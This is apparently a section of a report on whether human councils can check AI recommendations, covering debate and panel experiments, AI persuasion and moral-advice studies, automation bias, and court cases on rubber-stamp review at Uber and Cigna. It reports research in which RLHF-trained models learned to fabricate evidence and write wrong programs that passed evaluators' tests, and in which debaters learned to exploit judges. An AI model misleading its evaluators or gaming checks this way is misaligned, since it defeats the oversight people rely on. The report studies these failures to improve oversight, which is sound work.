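In a second experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching the web, and some also had the model's guidance on how to search. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even the incorrect ones. Letting council members do their own research is sensible, but their confidence afterwards is poor evidence that the system is right.

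Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because they asked more about the questions they found hard. But the good overall result could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and such cases become rarer as models improve.

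So a review procedure has to do better than simply deferring to the system, which gets harder as the system improves. If 50 of every 1,000 plans are unsound, a council that judged 70% of both sound and unsound plans correctly would stop 35 unsound plans but also refuse 285 sound ones. Its refusals are therefore more useful as reasons to re-examine a plan than as final verdicts.

### Panels: voting and discussion

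Carro and colleagues examined whether having several judges, as a council does, helps. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted the answers those people had already given, rather than asking panels to vote. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups out of 72 each time. With both ways of counting, the gain from before to after the debate is statistically significant (p = .028).

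Simple arithmetic predicts nearly the same result. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. With seven such people, the majority would be right 68% of the time. Voting can't raise accuracy more than this when each judge is not much better than chance, and it raises accuracy less when judges share a mistake. In groups where most members began with the false general belief, the majority after the debate was right only 42% of the time, compared with 83% where most began with the true one.

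Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In online chat rooms with a neutral coordinator, 127 people talked with others for three to ten minutes. Eighty of them were right before the discussion and 79 afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who instead talked with two AI models arguing for opposite answers went from 54.3% to 57.1% correct, a change well within chance. A few minutes of chat among strangers who had all read the same 600 words is a weak test of what a council could do in an afternoon with access to the hospital's records. Still, the result gives a council some reason to collect its members' verdicts before they start talking.

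The researchers varied panel size and diversity only with AI judges. Since those models already knew most of the facts, the researchers instructed each one to hold a true or a false general belief, and built panels in which the true or the false side had a majority of one. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve the result under any procedure. Discussion among seven copies of the same model lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In mixed panels of seven, with different models and different personal descriptions, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Since both the models and the descriptions varied, it is unclear which of them helped.

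Requiring agreement lowered accuracy the most. When three-judge panels of copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, and most of the loss came from panels whose majority had begun with the true belief. Even without this requirement, 25% of minority judges in such panels changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

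The more troubling question is which minorities gave way:

| AI panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| 7 copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| 3 mixed judges | 19% | 26% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11% | 28% |

Among copies, judges that were right and outnumbered gave way more often than judges that were wrong and outnumbered, although they had reported slightly more confidence. In mixed panels, the outnumbered judges that were wrong gave way more often. This contrast between copies and mixed judges is firm only for panels of seven, and the difference among copies alone is not statistically significant. The models were also following an instruction to believe something, which is a strange substitute for conviction, and nobody has yet run this experiment with people. Still, the possibility that people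 who are right and outnumbered give way more often matters to a council, because the member who knows the rural district and sees that the plan has left out its patients may well be a minority of one.

### When the judge is an AI system

A hospital might have a smaller, well-understood AI model screen plans before the council sees them. Results for such judges are mixed. When the models were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates about science, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance (p = .068). The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small open models also favoured whichever argument came first. When Gemma was told to hold the true general belief, it was right 95% of the time if the true argument came first and 29% if it came second.

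Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate succeed or fail, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Unlike in most earlier experiments, neither of the stronger models was assigned a position to defend. The judge did better with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

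In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairings were also the most capable ones. But a human council could easily fail in the same way if a member recorded the rival system's concern about bed numbers and nobody rang the ward to check it.

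Where debate worked, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. It cut those errors by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often judges rejected correct solutions, so the gain did not come from judges becoming more suspicious of all solutions. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit. Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides replied to each other, made no measurable difference, although those rounds could still matter when developers use debate to train a system.

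The size of the gap between judge and debater also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Elasky and colleagues summarise, studied oversight in four games, including debate, and measured the players' strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. At a given difference in rating, debate succeeded more often than the other three games. In all four, success became rarer as the overseen system grew stronger. This is the best available evidence that debate delays the problem of capability asymmetry but does not remove it. However, nobody can use these results to estimate how often a real council would succeed, because a group such as seven people reviewing a bed plan has no Elo rating.

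Kenton and colleagues found that debate did worst when the judge was either far weaker than the debaters or the same model, which suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because in the science experiment they were presumably the judges furthest below the debaters in capability and still improved, while small AI models did not. Carro and colleagues treat the moderate-gap explanation as tentative, because they did not vary the gap directly and because people and language models differ in more than capability.

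### Critiques and other written help

A single critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate, so a council might ask for a written list of possible flaws instead. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise, so a council cannot assume that its critic will improve as fast as the system it reviews. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in computer code. It helped people find errors, but critics of this kind also report problems that don't exist.

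Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. Such results are common. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that people tended to add value only where they were already better than the AI.

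Jain and colleagues looked for cases where people still had that advantage. People and an AI model checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

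The researchers then tried ten kinds of AI assistance for people. When the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. This suggests showing council members the ward records before the system's verdict on them. But as people gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful.

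A validating council also could not copy the whole arrangement. The AI's verdict stood without any human check on 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences, about 85%. A council that worked this way would approve most premises unread, relying on the system's own stated confidence. That may be reasonable for kidney results, where the system has a track record, but not for value weights.

People can stay attentive when AI helps them review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant never responds. The assistant did better than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. This resembles checking the factual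 part of a bed plan against a list, which is probably where a council can most easily do well.

### Systems trained on people's approval

Most of these experiments used AI systems that had not been trained on the judges' reactions, though developers often train on such reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how this training affects the people who check the answers.

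One study had people evaluate answers from two small language models, before and after training. One model answered reading questions from QuALITY, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained version.

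The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the training used a more general set of human preferences, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the terms used for a council, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first case and from 53% to 30% in the second. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

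People's comments and the models' outputs show how this happened. The reading model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up, and to defend wrong answers consistently. In the programming experiment, the researchers had noticed that people checking programs usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed every test its evaluators devised. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for. If a hospital's council always checks the bed count and a few kidney results, and a developer trains the system on the council's approvals, the system will learn to get those right, and its errors will be in things the council doesn't check.

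This did not require anyone to intend deception. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods, and a detection technique that almost perfectly identifies models deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on their models. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had only three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of several thousand words, so they were mostly judging the argument. More time would presumably help, but a council with an afternoon to review 200 premises would have similarly little time for each.

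Researchers have since tried using debate to train AI systems, so that an opponent can expose misleading answers. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that this reduced reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. The same year, Wells and colleagues found that training with debate and a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Both experiments used AI judges, so it remains unknown how well people would judge systems trained for years to debate in front of them.

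### From known answers to an ethical recommendation

All these scores depend on an answer key, which is why Carro and colleagues chose factual questions. Subjects on which people feel strongly often have no accepted answer, so a debate can change people's minds about them without improving their judgement.

Much of an ethical recommendation can be checked against known answers, though. Researchers could plant errors in test cases, such as a wrong bed count, a badly calibrated forecast, an invalid inference or a missing hospital, and see whether a debate, a critique or a bare list of evidence helps people find them. This would also correct several features that make the existing experiments a poor guide. Their judges knew that exactly one of two statements was true, whereas a council has to decide whether anything is wrong at all, in a stream of plans that are mostly sound. The science experiment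 was difficult because the content was unfamiliar, and no judge had to follow a long chain of reasoning. The judges were paid strangers who met the subject once, while council members can train, specialise and learn from their mistakes. The researchers also assigned the debaters the statements they defended, so the experiments do not show what happens when a capable system chooses the falsehood its judges are least able to detect.

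The value weights need a different kind of answer key, and the reading experiments suggest one. The correct answers in QuALITY are what several people concluded with no time limit, and the hurried judge scores a point for reaching the same conclusion. For a value weight, researchers could have some people spend a week on the rule about moving patients out of beds, questioning doctors, families and both AI systems, and then test whether people with similar values reach the same verdict after a ten-minute debate. If they usually do, short debates are a fair substitute for the long reflection that a council has no time for. If the debates push people towards verdicts that they abandon after a week, the council would be better off without them. Careful readers nearly always agree about what a passage says, but people who have spent a week thinking about who should lose a bed may still disagree,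 and the hurried judges could then be scored only against people who share their values.

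## Experiments on how AI advice changes people's moral judgements

Because there is no agreed standard for how much weight each value should get, researchers who study AI moral advice have mostly measured how highly people rate the advice and how far it changes their own judgement. Both matter to a validating council, because it could approve a system whose advice is impressive and influential whether or not that advice is sound.

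### Ratings of AI moral reasoning

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 had written the other, but the raters did not yet know that a machine was involved. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten measures, including virtue, intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. They had no clear preference on compassion, emotion and bias.

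The effect size was large (*r* = 0.64 in GPT-4's favour), but it mainly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, and their preference was slight. On a scale where 10 means preferring GPT-4 in every pair and 0 means no overall preference, the median was 1.4. The human passages were the best of those written by 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, so the study did not compare GPT-4 with experts. GPT-4's passages were also about 25% longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style.

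*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a companion study, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

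GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce differences in style. The 187 raters were online participants, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, while those who chose between the two picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a professional ethicist even when its style resembled his.

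All these ratings are of old models. Meincke and colleagues published in 2026 but collected these ratings in 2023, and *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) tested two GPT-3.5 models. Newer models may get higher ratings, but that would not show whether their advice is correct.

A high rating is evidence of correctness only if people rate correct advice above mistaken advice that is equally well written. These studies compared advice from different sources without establishing which advice was correct. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both called the act wrong, so raters were comparing two explanations of something they already believed. Appiah's dilemmas are harder, but they have no established correct answers. Developers also train many models on people's ratings, so high scores may partly result from that training.

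Ratings can also depend on who people think wrote the answer. In the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, 153 people read answers to moral dilemmas and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine, whoever had written them. They may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have assumed that answers they disliked came from one. A council member's agreement could therefore reflect a guess about the author as well as the merits of the answer.

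### Persuaded in both directions

A better test uses one adviser whose advice supports opposite conclusions. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in various ways, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it.

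The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a person can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, a person can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference.

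Some participants received advice favouring the wrong answer, whichever answer that is, and it swayed them too. If a council responds the same way, its approval reflects what the system recommended and is little evidence that the recommendation is sound.

People also failed to notice the influence. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have given the same answer without the advice, 80% said yes. But the answers they believed they would have given on their own still varied with which advice they had read. So asking council members whether the system swayed them is not a reliable check.

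The size of the effect is less certain. As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who had paid little attention were probably less affected, so the average effect across all participants may be smaller. This offers little reassurance about a council, whose members are supposed to read carefully.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, whether or not they trusted AI, and a conscientious council member could easily have that fear.

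Newer models are still inconsistent. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers to moral questions can depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A council can test for this without any moral expertise by asking the system the same question in several forms. If the system's view of the rule about moving patients out of beds changes with the labels, the members have no reason to defer to it, though a stable answer may still be wrong.

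### Advice that seems good enough

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas rather than runaway-trolley problems, which hardly anyone ever faces. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the generous option. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly on a 100-point scale. The advice was equally effective whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

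In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma and then asked an AI adviser about other problems. The researchers had set up the adviser to be either helpful or useless. When one person complained about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version far lower, yet when it later gave a sensible-looking recommendation on the original dilemma, it changed their answers about as much as the helpful version did. Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, but in this experiment a terrible track record made no measurable difference to the adviser's influence.

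Participants may have judged the recommendation by its reasons, which would be a good way to take moral advice. The third experiment tested this. All 663 participants received a recommendation to sell the laptop online or to take the selfish option in a similar dilemma. The recommendation came with plausible reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

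The plausible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. Answers moved about 8 points towards the recommendation across those two groups, and about 7 points away from it with the absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They cite a later trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which adding a short justification also did not make advice more persuasive.

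For a council, this would mean that members catch ridiculous arguments but miss ordinary bad ones. If one unsound plan in five came with a justification that anybody would find absurd, a council that caught all of those and deferred to the AI on the rest would detect 20% of unsound plans.

However, the plausible reasons were not very good. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the generous advice. The third experiment used only selfish advice, so it may show that weak reasons add little to a recommendation. Strong reasons might add more, especially if people had time to discuss them. Participants also didn't have to answer for their decisions.

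### AI systems against skilled persuaders

The evidence on recent models concerns persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it in a text conversation and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders, who included elite debaters, earned bonuses for doing well. The debaters chose the ten positions and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

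| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The changes are relative to people who had a neutral conversation. The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to have come from saying more. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with limits. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as those whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up.

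In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Neither outcome is a moral judgement of the kind measured in the trolley and laptop experiments. Agreement with a policy depends on both factual beliefs and values, and the experiment cannot separate them. A donation is a morally significant act, but people can give more because they learned what a pound buys, without changing their view of what they owe strangers. Neither outcome has a known correct answer, so the results don't show whether people ended up with better views.

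The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, which a hospital would presumably not ask of a system that drafts plans. A developer could still produce a similar effect by training the system on the council's approvals. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A council that votes on the day it hears the argument would vote before the effect had faded.

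### Automation bias and attempts to reduce it

Automation bias can occur even when nobody has argued well for a recommendation, so persuasion is only part of the problem. To measure this bias, researchers need advice they know is wrong and evidence that would expose the error.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that assistance built for immediate efficiency was associated with greater reliance over time, especially when systems gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is a policy commentary and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much worse they were or how long the effect would last.

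If the result holds for councils, rare errors would be especially dangerous. Members of a council that reviews only about one unsound plan a year may have spent months learning that checking is a waste of time before they see it. Testing a new council's vigilance in its first week would miss this decline.

Several safeguards have done poorly in the experiments on moral advice. Labelling the advice as AI-generated barely reduced its influence in the trolley experiment and did not detectably reduce it in the laptop one. People's initial distrust of AI may not last. In a second study by Meincke and colleagues, people who had not yet seen any advice said 72.6% of the time that they would rather get it from a human expert than from an AI system. A second group, who read advice from both with the sources labelled, preferred the human expert's advice 53.2% of the time. A third group, who read both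 without knowing the sources, preferred it 46.3% of the time.

Adding explanations is another common proposal, but the laptop experiment suggests that short explanations do not make people more discriminating unless the explanations are absurd. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that found explanations reduced over-reliance when engaging with them was easier than doing the task unaided, and when people had a reason to scrutinise the system's output. An explanation that points to one line in the ward register might meet the first condition, because a council member can look it up in a minute, but a forty-page argument for a value weight is much less likely to. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, bare evidence at first helped people more than an explained verdict, which is consistent with the Stanford analysis.

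Requiring people to record a judgement before they see the advice doesn't prevent it from influencing them. All participants in the second and third laptop experiments recorded a judgement first, and the advice still moved them. In the second experiment, the average change was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. These experiments can't show whether recording a judgement first reduced the influence, because they had no comparison group that skipped this step.

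Recording each council member's answer before they see the AI's advice is still useful because it helps show the advice's influence. Participants in the trolley experiment gave no first answer, and the advice skewed their later guesses about what they would have said without it. If a council member first writes down "refuse" and then votes to approve, the others can ask why. The member may have a good reason or may have simply deferred to the AI.

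Limiting how much the system writes had a clearer effect in the persuasion experiments. When the AI systems were held to the debaters' length and speed, their influence fell by about 4 points. A council could easily impose a word limit, but a limit also removes true and relevant claims. The experiment measured changes in opinion, so it does not show whether shorter arguments would help a council tell sound plans from unsound ones.

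### Recognising wiser values

A council must sometimes change its mind to benefit from a system with better moral judgement, although influence has so far looked mostly like a threat. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) provides the most encouraging evidence that people can recognise better values. It proposes a way to combine many people's values into a guide for training AI models, and reports a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans.

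The participants considered three deliberately divisive questions that someone might put to a chatbot, including a request for advice about abortion. The procedure had three stages:

1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering the question. It looked for criteria that the person would use in making a choice and cared about for their own sake.
2. The interview produced a "values card", which states such a criterion concretely. Instead of the word "tradition", for example, a card might speak of helping the person find relatives or friends with more life experience.
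3. Participants compared pairs of cards and said which was wiser for the question at hand.

The comparisons formed what the researchers call a moral graph. Each link joins two values in a particular context and points to the one that people judged wiser. A value with many links pointing to it ranks highest in that context, but a different value may rank highest in another.

Afterwards 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had told participants who counted as an expert. This suggests that people can recognise a good answer to a moral question even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

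If people could check moral proposals from a far more capable AI system in the same way, a council could judge the system's values without matching its intelligence.

The study gives this hope some support but did not test it. The winning values came from other participants, so the people proposing values and the people judging them differed in ability only as much as people ordinarily do. A woman who has faced a decision about abortion knows things that others don't, but most people can understand them when she explains. An AI system's proposal might rest on thousands of cases that nobody could review, or on a moral pattern that no explanation makes clear. People's choices between two short cards are weak evidence of how they would handle either kind of proposal.

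There is also no independent evidence that the values people called wiser were wiser. If moral truth depends on what people would endorse after reflection, their votes are at least some evidence. But the trolley and laptop experiments show that a few fluent sentences can easily change a moral judgement, and people can call a card wiser because it is better worded. The 89% figures measure satisfaction with the process, and people can be satisfied with a mistaken result.

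Researchers could test the hope more directly by adding cards that sound wise but have a known defect. One card might use warm language about respecting every patient's dignity while implying that the hospital should never treat anyone who cannot give consent. If people ranked it low after considering that implication, they would be judging more than the wording. The researchers could then make the implications harder to see and find the point at which people stopped noticing them.

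A hospital could use Klingefjord and colleagues' method for the dispute about beds, although they did not design it for approving plans. A doctor might propose a card about giving each bed to the patient who would gain most from it, and a nurse might propose one about not abandoning a patient whose treatment has begun. Someone who had thought only about total years of life might find the nurse's card wiser after reading it. The system would still need a number for its value weight, and the card doesn't include how many years of a newcomer's life would justify stopping another patient's care.

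## Human sign-off in practice: cases and legal tests

Companies have had people approve automated decisions for years, and some of these arrangements have ended up in court. The systems were much simpler than one that ranks 65 patients from 200 premises, and a reviewer with the file and an hour could probably have followed what they did. Even so, the review became a formality, or the company could not show otherwise. A gap in capability between the system and its reviewer is therefore only one reason approval can become meaningless.

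### Uber's fraud reviewers

Between 2018 and 2020 Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers, accusing them of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing the income from an app clearly has such effects, so the dispute was largely about whether the decisions were solely automated.

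BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* summarises the two-stage process that Uber described. Software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of a risk team then looked at the case, and under their protocols they had to consider other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud. On paper they were a council in which each member had a veto, because according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber deactivated a driver only if both agreed.

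In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that people had made the decisions about its drivers, without testing the human review. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers had not contested this account, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The three scholars themselves thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

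In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the four drivers. In the translation quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber had not shown that its reviewers in Kraków did "much more than a purely symbolic act". It had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had or how they influenced the outcome, and nobody had heard the three drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

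The court found that Uber had not shown that the two reviewers did more than approve whatever the software flagged, but it did not find that this was all they did. The published accounts do not give the time spent on each case or the share of fraud alerts that the team rejected. If the team had rejected a third of the alerts after investigating them, its review would be hard to call symbolic, although that figure would not show that it had rejected the right ones.

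The court had good reason to consider the interview, since a driver can supply a fact that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a long detour. But an interview is weak evidence of meaningful review unless it sometimes changes the result, because a company that has read the judgment could easily add a phone call to its procedure and change nothing else.

Uber said that its process included meaningful human review and that the ruling concerned only a few drivers. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the District Court imposed the penalties in October 2023 because Uber had still not explained the automated decisions to two of the drivers. Uber had instead supplied more information about its human review.

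In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that had received the original complaint, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations of drivers for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

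If the findings of 2023 and 2026 both stand, a driver suspected of fraud lost access automatically, and human reviewers later decided whether to restore it. Similarly, a council that sees the bed plan after the wards have begun to follow it would be deciding whether to reverse it.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summons on behalf of drivers in seven countries, alleges that Uber's system offers rides and sets pay without any human intervention. If Article 22 covers each offer of a ride, no plausible number of reviewers could keep up with the volume.

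### Cigna's doctors

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes a program called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The program compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

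At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Ten minutes for each would have taken 50,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody went without care because patients had already been treated. Even if all of this is true, the doctors' approval was a formality. With an average of 1.2 seconds, they could hardly have based their decisions on anything particular to the patient. The refusals may still have been right, since a list that matches tests to diagnoses may usually be accurate. The doctors had the training to judge a claim and the authority to pay it, but they could not use either without the file and the time to read it.

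Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that it had denied them the individual medical review they were owed. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not determine how the doctors worked.

Amazon's warehouses show that outsiders can learn little about human review from the fact that supervisors can override a system. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. At a Baltimore warehouse with roughly 2,500 full-time workers, about 300 lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. To judge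 whether the supervisors mattered, one would need to know how many proposed dismissals they stopped and why.

### Rules that make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green made the first systematic case that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. His survey, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022), covers 41 policies. Nineteen of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, and twelve of those let a person ask for human intervention afterwards. Green compares what such policies expect of people with research on what people can do, and concludes that people often cannot provide this oversight reliably. The policies still give governments a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits.

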